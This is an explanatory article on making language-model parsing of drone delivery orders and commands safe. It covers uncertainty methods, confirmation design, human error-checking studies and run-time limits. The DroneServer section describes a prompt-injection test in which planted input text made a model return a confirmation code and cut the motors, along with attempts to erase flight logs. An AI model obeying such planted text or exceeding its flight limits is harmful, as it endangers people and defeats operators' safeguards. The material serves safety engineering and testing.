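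A different model is a better check than another run of the same one, though often not by much. Among questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing both models with better ones may make the comparison less informative.

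A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so two models are likely to make some of the same errors by chance. An order from node 7 has 34 wrong destinations, so random errors will rarely match. If both models return the same wrong station, the cause is probably in the request. For example, if a request says "the hospital" and there are two, both models may choose the City Hospital because it is better known.

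Disagreement between runs of the parser is much stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer. If two runs on the same request return different stations, at least one must be wrong, and the system should ask the user which one they meant. Ten runs that return the same station show mainly that the parser is consistent, because it can repeat the same mistake.

### Spoken commands to a group of drones

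Stated confidence can also decide whether a drone carries out a spoken command. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, describe a system for an operator who supervises several drones by voice. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech, and a small language model called Rnj-1 parses the transcript into an order with four parts:

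$$c=(i,t,p,k)$$

The intent $i$ is one of 13 actions, such as INSPECT, LAND or ABORT, or UNKNOWN if the command is unclear. The target $t$ is one of five drones, one of three teams, or all drones. The parameters $p$ hold details such as a location, and $k$ is the model's confidence in its interpretation, from 0 to 1. Separate planning software handles the steps that follow.

The system then decides what to do with the order:

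1. It rejects an action that the drone can't perform in its current state, such as landing when it isn't flying.
2. If $k$ is below a confirmation threshold, it asks the operator to repeat the command.
3. If the command needs a target and several fit, it starts a procedure to settle which one the operator means. If none fits, it notifies the operator.
4. If the action is critical, such as aborting a mission, it asks for confirmation however high $k$ is.
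5. It executes any other order if $k$ reaches a higher execution threshold, and otherwise asks for confirmation.

Ameri and colleagues give no values for the two thresholds, but they do specify a penalty for phonetic correction of homophones (words that sound alike). If the transcript reads "drone too", the model may change it to "drone two" but must lower $k$ by at least 0.1. For example, if the execution threshold were 0.85 and the correction lowered $k$ from 0.90 to 0.80, the operator would have to confirm the order.

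A program generated the test commands from a grammar, and a speech synthesiser read them in imitation of 14 recorded voices with 11 regional accents. No real operators took part. The system processed each recording twice, once clean and once with added background noise. The team also left the target out of commands with a probability of 15%, and changed harmless intents into critical ones, such as "report" into "abort", with a probability of 5%. They ran 10,000 iterations.

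| Measure | Clean, no correction | Clean, with correction | Noisy, no correction | Noisy, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right intent (%) | 84.84 | 91.50 | 76.01 | 84.64 |
| Right target (%) | 57.43 | 75.41 | 51.27 | 70.43 |
| Both right (%) | 50.56 | 70.48 | 42.47 | 62.85 |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 0.320 | 0.074 | 0.414 | 0.153 |

Phonetic correction helped a lot, but almost a quarter of the targets were still wrong in clean audio. The catastrophic failure rate is the proportion of critical commands, such as landing or aborting, that the system executed by mistake. Since the policy requires the operator to confirm critical actions, these figures apparently leave out the operator's answer. A rate of 0.074 would be far too high without confirmation.

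The test conditions account for some of the errors. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, and a command without a target may be impossible to complete. Results could be better with real operators, or worse if the operators are hurried or close to the rotors.

Ameri and colleagues don't report whether $k$ is calibrated, even though both thresholds depend on it. The parser also receives only text. If Whisper transcribes "drone two" as "drone too", the odd spelling hints at a mistake, but "drone three" is a normal command, and nothing in the text would lower $k$. The speech recogniser's probabilities could reflect this uncertainty, so the decision should use them too.

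The choice of words affects the error rate too. Whisper transcribed "one" as "won", "four" as "for" and "red" as "read", and it turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". The system recognised "altitude" almost perfectly even in noise, but did worst on "zoom". Longer and more distinctive names would therefore prevent some errors that phonetic correction has to repair. In a network of 36 stations, "thirteen" and "thirty" sound alike and are both valid station numbers, so a phonetic rule could not determine which one a customer meant. Saying the digits separately, as "one three" and "three zero", would help.

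### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo is an early and influential attempt to decide when a robot should ask for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, based it on conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Applied to "the hospital", it would work like this:

1. A language model lists four possible readings, labelled A to D. The software adds E, for "an option not listed here".
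2. The model has to pick a letter, and the software records the probability of each. This avoids a problem with whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
3. Beforehand, the developer has run 400 example requests with known answers. Each has a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right letter, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. The developer sorts the 400 scores from low to high. For a success rate of 85%, the cut-off is number $\lceil401\times0.85\rceil=341$ in the list. Suppose that score is 0.8.
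5. For a new request, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-0.8=0.2$. With 0.55 for node 14 and 0.40 for node 22, it keeps both.
6. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least the chosen probability:

$$P(y\in C)\ge1-\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $C$ is the set, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate the developer accepts. If the new request comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. KnowNo also tightens the cut-off slightly to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

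The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards certain letters, but KnowNo still reached its target with it by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the PaLM 2 version chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without any help.

The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the examples, people answer correctly, the text describes everything relevant in the scene, and the robot can carry out the plan. A delivery service would break the first condition whenever it opened a station, entered a new town or attracted a different kind of customer.

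For a 99.9% target, the developer needs at least 999 labelled requests, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every option. With exactly 999, the worst score among them sets the cut-off, so one badly worded example could make the system ask almost every user for clarification.

The guarantee also applies to the failure rate across all requests, not to the rate among those on which the robot acts without asking. In the kitchen tests, the target failure rate was at most 15%, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases. If all the allowed failures fell among those cases, 45% of the unassisted actions would be wrong. KnowNo therefore sets no useful limit on the error rate for orders that nobody checks, which are the ones that matter most to a delivery company.

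### Clear, ambiguous and infeasible commands

Asking the user a question doesn't help if the command is impossible to carry out, such as a delivery to another country. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), developed around the same time as KnowNo, separates these infeasible commands from ambiguous ones. It runs the model 15 times with different example prompts and a shuffled list of objects, then measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If they differ little, the command counts as clear. Otherwise, CLARA prompts the model to assess whether the robot could do the task. If it could, the command is ambiguous and the model writes a question for the user. If not, the command is infeasible.

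On a set of 5,222 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots, the best version classified 71% correctly. Park and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold so that about one clear command in five counts as uncertain. In a delivery service, customers who gave such commands would get a needless question or even a refusal.

A model can give similar answers even when a command is ambiguous. In one published failure, a user told the cooking robot to "cook something delicious", and CLARA treated the command as clear because the model tended to choose bacon. An ambiguous delivery request would also be treated as clear if the parser nearly always chose the City Hospital. The feasibility check in ordinary code detects infeasible orders more reliably than the model does.

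### What has replaced them

KnowNo and two other conformal methods later performed poorly on *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Each pair has an ambiguous and a clear version of the same task, such as pouring coffee into "a mug" or "a ceramic mug". Ivanova and colleagues concluded that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty, though the models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old.

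*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) identifies overconfidence as one reason models ask too many questions. If a model is often confidently wrong on the examples, the cut-off has to be very permissive, which makes the sets of remaining options larger. The paper proposes that the model first infer what the user may intend and then rate the options for each intention. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the model to produce smaller sets, which also reduces requests for help. In *DROM* (2026), a small classifier handles requests with exactly one option left and passes the rest to a language model rather than to the user. This saves about 1.2 seconds per request on average.

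CATWAY is the most direct successor to both systems. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the cost of each mistake:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The software estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If a request is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous, the expected loss is $5(1-p)$ for executing and $p$ for asking, so the robot executes when $p$ is above 5/6. If the request is either clear or unsafe, $p$ must exceed 18/19 for the robot to execute it. A company can change the losses assigned to each mistake and get new thresholds without retuning.

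The probabilities combine a vote over ten samples with separate ratings for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner shows that the vote alone is too crude, because the model often labels a request "clear" in all ten samples. Every such request gets the same estimate, so the system has to execute all of them or none. With two of six model set-ups, a system based only on the vote never executed a clear instruction.

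Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions and tested it with three small models. CATWAY's average cost per household instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. In new settings, such as a production cell, its cost was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, but never significantly higher. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, though the true rate could still be about 2% by the rule of three. Each decision requires eleven model outputs instead of one, which is acceptable for a parcel delivery that takes minutes.

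Models that receive no special instructions usually fail to hold back from acting when they should. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave models photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out, such as moving "the wooden block" when there are several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. Changes to the prompt raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 16.5% to 93.6%. This is a large improvement that takes little effort, but a model that refused everything would score 100% on these instructions, so the figure doesn't show how often the new prompts would make a model hold back on clear instructions.

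### Which questions to ask

People are a poor guide to when a delivery parser should ask for clarification. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person tells another what to build in Minecraft. The builders often asked about missing details, such as the colour or orientation of a block, but they hardly ever asked what an ambiguous "that one" or "the red end" referred to. They chose an interpretation, built something and then often asked "like that?"

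Experts had marked 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene. The human builders asked about none of them, while Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about 5. The sample is small, and the prompt told the models that they must ask if an instruction was unclear. However, people asked about missing task details more readily than the models did.

A parser for drone commands should ask about unclear references that a person would not question, because a drone can't take back a box it has left at the wrong hospital. Guessing and then checking works in Minecraft because blocks are easy to move. In one dialogue, a builder misread "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo much of the structure, but lost only some time.

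It is better for a clarifying question to name the choices, as in "City Hospital or Children's Hospital?" If the customer taps one of two buttons, the station goes straight into the order and the parser can't misread it. In one of CLARA's examples, the user asks for a block and the model replies, "Please provide more information about the criteria for selecting a block". A customer could answer that in many ways, and the parser would have to interpret the reply. Code can build multiple-choice questions from the station list for every field that is missing or has more than one possible value. Free text should remain available for a customer who wants none of the choices.

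The developer also has to decide what happens if the request is still unclear after the user answers. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot, built on CLARA's approach, that asks one question about a command like "take that". If it still can't identify the object, it picks the most likely one. That is reasonable for a cup, since the user can send the robot back, but an unclear order for a parcel should go to an employee or not be carried out.

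Customers who get a question with every order may start tapping the first button without reading, which would also make their confirmation of the completed order less reliable. The system should therefore ask mainly about the destination and about weights close to a drone's limit, where errors are most serious.

### Rewriting the request instead of asking

A system can also handle a vague instruction by silently replacing it with a precise one, as TGIT does for drones that navigate by camera. *Speaking the Navigator's Language* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a drone's software depends heavily on the style of its training instructions. A typical training instruction tells the drone to turn right and fly 30 metres straight ahead to a grey, rectangular building with a flat roof, whereas a person might just say "Fly toward the building ahead."

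On 203 simulated flights, the navigation software reached the goal 31.03% of the time with the original instructions and 11.33% with instructions from 16 people. TGIT adds a second model that takes the short instruction and a camera image and writes a detailed command for the navigation software. During training, this model writes three versions of each command, and the navigation software flies all of them in simulation. Each flight is scored mostly on whether it reached the goal, and the model learns to prefer the kind of wording that scored best. Training doesn't change the navigation software.

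With the rewritten commands, the success rate on the human instructions nearly tripled to 32.51%, slightly above the rate for the originals. (The paper's discussion calls this result "unmeasured", but the abstract and results table report it, so the remark is probably left over from an earlier draft.) TGIT achieved this gain without asking any questions, but about two in three flights still ended more than 20 metres from the goal.

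Rewriting is suitable when the user's meaning is clear and only the wording doesn't suit the software. Adding that the building ahead is grey and has a flat roof doesn't change the request if there is only one building. If there are two, the rewriting model has to choose one, and its detailed command no longer shows that the request was ambiguous. During training, the simulator had the correct goal and could penalise a wrong guess. In a real flight, TGIT writes one command without this feedback.

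If a customer asks for a delivery to "the hospital", a rewriting step might produce "Deliver the 3 kg box from node 7 to node 14". A parser would then report high confidence, ten samples of its output would agree, and a test that looks for the destination in the rewritten text would find "node 14". The rewrite would hide the ambiguity from all three checks without establishing which hospital the customer meant. A service that rewrites requests should therefore check the original message for ambiguity first and keep it with the order for later checks.

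## Confirmation by a person before dispatch

If a parser returns station 4 for "node 14" with high confidence, the error won't trigger a clarification question. The system can still show the whole order to a person before the drone leaves. The customer is the best person to check it, because only the customer is sure to know what the request meant. A dispatcher at the delivery company can compare the order with the message, but can't tell which of two hospitals the customer meant.

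### A good and a bad confirmation

Suppose the customer with the 3 kg box adds "and keep it upright" to the request. This would be a bad confirmation:

```
Your delivery is ready to go!
Are you sure?                  [Yes]   [No]
```

Customers will press Yes because they are sure that they want the box delivered. Nothing on the screen could alert them to a wrong station. This would be a good one:

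Before a drone is dispatched, a confirmation screen can show the person how the system interpreted their request. For example, it might list a 3 kg delivery from Station 7, Market Square, to Station 14, City Hospital, arriving by 5:00 pm on Tuesday 8 June 2027, with a map for each station. The screen can also show any part of the request that was not included, such as "keep it upright", and explain that the drones can't guarantee this.

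[Send to City Hospital]        [Change something]
```

If the parser had written 4, the second line would read "Station 4, Harbour Road", and the pin would be in another part of town, which is much easier to notice than a missing digit. The app has to place the pin using the coordinates the drone will fly to. If it searches for the address again to draw the map, it may show the right town while the order contains the wrong one.

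The weight needs its unit, and a customer who wrote "7 lb" should see "7 lb (3.2 kg)". The full date matters because the customer never named a day, and "tomorrow" would look right even if the software had calculated the wrong date. The last entry shows the customer a request that the order can't include, while there is still time to choose a courier. The button includes the destination, so someone who reads only the button still sees the most important field.

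When the model that read the request also writes the confirmation message, the message can be worse than "Are you sure?", because it looks like a real check. If the customer asks for node 14 and the model puts node 4 in the order, the message may still say "node 14", and the customer then approves the wrong order. Ordinary code should instead fill in the message from the order's fields, as it should whenever a system turns an order back into words.

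Confirmation must also come from a person. Ramos Silva and Burke found that the model's own answer to a confirmation request cannot replace a person's approval on a separate channel that the model can't read or write to. In a delivery app, the customer's tap should go directly to the ordering software, not back through the model.

### NELV's separate approvals

NELV splits confirmation into three steps, each with its own button. Clicking Plan Route accepts the parser's text plan, clicking Plan Path accepts the route, and clicking Upload Path accepts the path. On the control platform, the pilot can still delete waypoints or move them on a map.

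| The pilot approves | What the pilot sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Text plan | The parser's fields, such as target, range and number of drones | A missing value, or a default the pilot didn't want |
| Route | The places on a map, in sequence | A place in the wrong town, or a poor choice of stops |
| Path | The waypoints, with controlled airspace and weather risks where they matter | A detour, or a flight through bad weather |

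Two of the demonstrations by Yuan and colleagues show confirmation working. In the forest patrol, the text plan showed that the system had defaulted to one drone, so the pilot could correct the number. For a flight from New York to Los Angeles, the system displayed several possible routes, and the pilot chose the cheapest instead of the default.

Separate approvals help only if each one shows the pilot something new. On the short patrol, the path was the same as the route, so at the third approval the pilot saw a picture they had already accepted. The approval buttons also move the mission forward, so a pilot in a hurry could click through all three without studying what they were approving. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many errors pilots catch this way.

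A dispatcher could use the same three steps for an unusual mission. But a parcel customer has no reason to approve a path and can't judge one, so a single screen showing the order and a map is enough.

### Read-backs between pilots and controllers

Aviation has relied on read-backs for decades. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. In both a read-back and a customer's confirmation, the person who gave the order checks how it was interpreted.

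Two studies of recorded radio traffic measured how well this works for aircraft en route between airports. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used tapes from eight US control centres, and *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) used recordings from Kansas City.

| Study | Hours | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
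|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | 47 | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 10 | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

Controllers corrected 31 of 36 errors, or 86%. The samples are small, and nine errors alone are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 60%.

*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites much higher miss rates from other studies, including 40% for control towers. It also cites a study of traffic near airports in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers let 92% of those errors pass. That study may have defined errors more strictly. Pilots rarely repeat an instruction word for word, and controllers accept most of the differences because the meaning is clear. In one exchange, a pilot left out the direction of a turn and the controller said nothing, perhaps because only one direction led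 to the destination.

Cardosi also found that instructions with five or more pieces of information made up only 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors, an error rate of about 5%. The order summary that a dispatcher confirms should therefore be short. In another 29 cases, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these mismatches led to a correction. Controllers seem to be better at noticing a wrong value than at noticing that the wrong aircraft has answered. A dispatcher with several orders open could similarly approve the right details for the wrong customer.

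Software can help by pointing out the difference. Retired controllers who advised Chen and colleagues wanted a display that showed the instruction and the read-back together, with the mismatch in another colour. Finding the mismatch in free speech takes some understanding of language. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a system that monitors read-backs, a pilot repeats "heading 330" as "30" and the call sign CCA 118 as CCA 1118. One component of the system accepted this read-back and rejected another that differed only in wording. A language model caught the errors in the first and accepted the second. These two cases were chosen as examples, so they don't give an error rate. A dispatcher's screen could use the same layout, with the customer's message beside the order and the words "node 14" lined up with the destination field.

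Controllers probably catch a larger share of errors than customers or dispatchers in a delivery service would. Controllers are trained, they have to listen, and they gave the instruction only seconds earlier. Customers have also just given the instruction, but they are not trained or required to check it. Dispatchers can be trained and required to check, but they are checking an order that somebody else wrote.

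### Customers who don't look

Research on voting machines better shows how ordinary people check a record. With a ballot-marking device, the voter makes choices on a touchscreen and the machine prints them on paper. The voter can read the printout before putting it into the scanner that counts the votes. A wrong candidate on the printout is a plausible wrong value, like a wrong station in an order.

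Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, held a mock election with machines that changed votes on the printout. According to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020), 40% of participants checked the printout without a prompt, and 6.6% noticed the error. A sign above the scanner telling them to check made little difference. Real voters don't seem to check much more carefully. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study at a polling place where half the voters didn't inspect the printout. The others looked at it for 3.9 seconds on average, although it covered 18 contests.

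Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) tested 108 people with altered ballots and concluded that most can find such errors but usually don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants who were required to compare the printout with the list they had voted from made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests.

A customer might do better than 6.6%, because an order has about five fields instead of 18 contests, the customer wants the box to arrive, and many people now expect AI systems to make mistakes. But the participants who were almost perfect had a list in front of them and an instruction to compare every line, and a customer has neither. The gap between the two results suggests that developers should put more effort into getting customers to compare than into making the text clearer.

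### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. The more often people saw a warning, the less attention they paid to it, but small changes in its appearance helped. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that these changes improved both attention to the warning and adherence to it by 20 percent.

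Confirmation dialogs seem to stay effective longer when they force people to interact with the important field. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a request to install software. Some saw the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft". Several versions of the dialog blocked the install button until the user had retyped the name, moved the mouse across it or waited for its letters to appear. The best versions cut the share of people who took the risky option by up to half.

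In a further experiment, the same team showed people one dialog many times and then put vital information in a field that had been irrelevant. People whose dialog made them wait or act were two to three times as likely to notice. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured the effect of repetition itself. Repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change in an ordinary dialog, but it had no such effect with the two designs that made people interact with the field.

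These participants were doing paid online tasks and had little to lose, so the exact rates probably don't apply to deliveries. Repetition should affect dispatchers, who might approve hundreds of orders a day, much more than a customer who sends one parcel a month.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. Some recent figures come from programmers approving commands proposed by an AI coding tool. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced the command in one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

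An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 that it let through, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. If delivery errors behave the same way, customers will catch a smaller share of the errors that get past the checks in code than of errors in general. Developers should therefore test confirmations with plausible wrong values, not obvious nonsense.

The experiment can't separate automation bias from habituation or boredom, because no group reviewed the same commands from a human colleague. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The result is more relevant to dispatchers than to customers because dispatchers, like the testers, approve a long series of requests they didn't make. The steep fall within one session is a good reason to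 limit how many orders each dispatcher has to approve.

In ordinary use, programmers reject 3% of a tool's requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught. But the difference suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. One confirmation screen for the whole order is therefore likely to work better than a separate "OK?" for every field.

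### When a confirmation is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an order is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong orders that the customer would catch, $L$ the loss from a wrong delivery and $c$ the cost of asking. The cost includes the customer's time, sales lost to impatience, and correct orders that customers change by mistake. The rule for clarification questions assumed that asking always reveals the error. A confirmation prevents only the share $r$ of the expected loss $pL$, so it pays if

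$$p\,r\,L>c$$

Suppose 2% of orders are wrong, customers catch 70% of those, a wrong delivery costs $50 and a confirmation costs $0.20. The benefit is

$$0.02\times0.70\times\$50=\$0.70$$

so the company gains $0.50 per order. Confirmation would still pay with an error rate of 0.6%, but not with one of 0.5%.

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and probably optimistic for a screen that customers can dismiss with one tap. The next table keeps the 2% error rate but uses the catch rates from the studies. The medicine column assumes an average loss of $5,000 per wrong delivery. This figure is invented, and it covers drugs for which a wrong delivery is harmless as well as a few for which it could be fatal.

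| Share of errors caught | Basis | Benefit for a parcel | Benefit for a medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | En route controllers | $0.86 | $86 |
| 70% | Assumption above | $0.70 | $70 |
| 60% | Tower controllers | $0.60 | $60 |
| 13.6% | Testers of the coding tool | $0.14 | $13.60 |
| 6.6% | Voters in the mock election | $0.07 | $6.60 |

For an ordinary parcel, the confirmation is worthwhile only if customers catch at least 20% of the errors. If they click through as the voters or the testers did, the company would do better to drop or redesign the screen.

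For a medicine, asking for confirmation saves more than it costs in every row. But with voters' catch rate, the errors that get through still cause an expected loss of about $93 per order, so a confirmation can be worth its cost and still leave the service unsafe. A better, more demanding check would have the patient choose the destination again from a list, without seeing the parser's choice, and have code compare the two. If this costs $1 and catches 70% of errors, the net benefit is $69, compared with $6.40 for the tap that most people ignore. It also depends less on attention, because if the patient chooses the right station, the code detects the parser's error even when the patient hasn't noticed it.

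Asking people to confirm fewer orders can help if repetition makes them careless. In the invented test of 1,000 orders with confidence scores, the 200 lowest-scoring orders contained 55 of the 95 errors. If the company asks only about those 200 and people catch 70% of the errors, it spends $40 to save $1,925. If it asks about all 1,000 and people catch only 10%, it spends $200 to save $475. Asking about every order is better only if people still catch at least 44% of the errors.

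Customers who order occasionally will plausibly check each order carefully, so they should confirm every one. Dispatchers are much less likely to check every order carefully and should therefore see only those with a reason for concern, such as a new address, a weight near the drone's limit or a request that the system couldn't handle. The company can measure dispatchers' attention by adding a few orders with known errors, which the software removes before dispatch even if the dispatcher confirms them.

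In an emergency, the main drawback of asking for confirmation is delay. If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% a minute, a ten-second confirmation lowers it by about 1.2 to 1.7%. If 2% of commands contain a wrong address and confirmation catches 70% of those errors, it would prevent a wrong delivery in 1.4% of cases, so the benefit and the harm are roughly equal. A defibrillator drone should therefore take off at once, while the dispatcher reads the address back to the caller and redirects the drone if it is wrong.

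## Limits the vehicle enforces without the model

Delivery drones need limits that still work in the air, because some wrong orders will get past the code, the clarification questions and the customer. A defibrillator drone also depends on these limits if it takes off before anyone has confirmed the address. The limits should be built into software and equipment that no language model can change, such as the program that passes commands to the drone, the autopilot, the scale at the loading station and the latch that releases the parcel.

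### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers normally establish that software is safe before it flies by writing down its requirements and testing the code against each one. That doesn't work for a language model, because nobody can specify the correct answer to every plain-language request. Run-time assurance instead limits the consequences during the flight if the model goes wrong. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal in which a simple, dependable controller protects a more capable one that engineers can't fully trust.

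The main reference is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. It divides such a system into five parts:

1. The complex function is the part that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a language model.
2. The input manager checks the data that the other safety parts use, for example by comparing two sensors.
3. The safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
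4. The switch determines whose commands reach the aircraft, as the monitor directs.
5. The recovery function takes over when the monitor detects trouble, and might make the drone return or land.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. A drone that flies at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to react and brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 15 metres per second, with one second to react and braking of 3 metres per second squared, that is 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 m. The monitor must therefore step in at least that far inside the geofence, plus a few metres for errors in the measured position.

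Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designer needs a monitor and a recovery function for every situation in which the complex function may operate. If a drone can only recover by landing where it is, nothing protects it over a lake, so the designer has to add another recovery function or keep the drone away from the lake. The safety parts must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. That is feasible because a geofence is fairly simple geometry, while a language model has billions of parameters.

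### How DroneServer checks a command

In DroneServer, the language model commands the flight itself, so it shows what such limits can do when a model goes wrong in the air. Suppose the model commands the drone to fly to station 14 at a height of 60 m. Ramos Silva and Burke put every command through the same sequence of checks on a ground server:

1. Does the program sending the command have permission to control the drone, or only to read its data?
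2. Does the drone's current state allow the command?
3. How dangerous is this type of command?
4. Has the program sent too many such commands in a short time?
5. If the command is dangerous, does it carry a valid confirmation code?
6. Are the height, speed and coordinates within their limits?
7. Is the target inside the geofence?
8. Does the drone meet the remaining conditions for the command?

If a command fails a check, the server sends nothing to the drone and reports to the model which rule the command broke and what might fix it. A fault in the checking code also blocks the command. The checks typically take 0.12 milliseconds, while the models typically take 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per step.

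The server puts fewer restrictions on commands that make the drone safer. An emergency landing or return needs no confirmation code and has no rate limit. If its data about the drone is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back.

The confirmation code was the weak point, because the server gave it to the same model that had to send it back. In one mission, the model's input contained planted text telling it to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, each time with the simulated drone on the ground. The height limit blocked the climb whenever a model commanded it, because no code could override that limit.

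A parser is less vulnerable to this kind of attack. A delivery request could contain the same planted text, but the parser can only fill in an order, and the order has no field for cutting the motors. The text could still make the parser change the destination.

### What 1,037 trials tested

In each trial, one model flew one mission once. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, of which 1,010 were simulated flights with real autopilot software. They tested 22 models, counting Grok 4.20 twice because it flew both with and without reasoning. In the core trials, eleven models each flew eight missions five times on each of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The missions included flying a square, returning to the launch point and obeying an order to leave the permitted zone.

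The verdicts came from flight data, the server's log and a record of the messages between server and drone. A model couldn't alter any of these, and its own report of the mission didn't count towards the score.

The other 27 trials used real quadcopters weighing less than 250 g, and 25 passed. These drones flew inside netted cages, no higher than 3 m and no faster than 2 m/s, while a safety pilot held a switch that could stop the motors. The trials show that the system works with real hardware, but they provide little evidence about deliveries across a town.

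### The geofence results

To test the geofence, the researchers told the models to fly a drone to a point 50 km away. In 48 of 110 core trials, the model declined and sent no such command. In the other 62, the model sent the command and the server rejected it, so no drone left the zone in any trial.

Ramos Silva and Burke flew the same mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server they had developed DroneServer from. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the model failed to keep the drone inside the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

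The 62 refusals in 62 trials are a strong result but limited evidence about the fence, because the fence is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input, and every trial used a point far outside it. Harder tests would include a point one metre outside the fence and a straight flight between two permitted points that crosses a forbidden corner.

The researchers also found faults in the safety code. A height-limit check could have hidden a breach of the geofence, and one mode of the emergency stop cut the motors without requiring a code. GPT-5.2 used that mode in one trial before the team fixed it. The geofence also runs on the ground server, so another program with its own connection to the drone could bypass it. A delivery company should therefore set a second geofence in the autopilot.

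### Ten seconds without a clock

In one mission, the model had to make the drone take off, hold its position for about ten seconds and land. Only 26 of 110 holds were within two seconds of that target, and 53 ended before eight seconds. The shortest lasted 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7.

The models in this system had no clock and could let time pass only by calling another function, such as asking for the drone's status. If each step takes 2.4 seconds, three status requests make a hold of 7.2 seconds and four make one of 9.6 seconds. A slower connection would lengthen the hold even if the model made the same decisions.

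The original scoring did not include the length of the hold. Including it reduces the number of models that pass at least 90% of the routine missions from eight to one on ArduPilot and from seven to three on PX4.

Ramos Silva and Burke recommend putting a timestamp in every reply and adding a function that waits for a set time. The same applies to delivery-drone instructions such as "wait two minutes for the customer" or "don't land before five". The parser can extract the two minutes, but the autopilot or server has to count them.

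### Failed flights that models called successes

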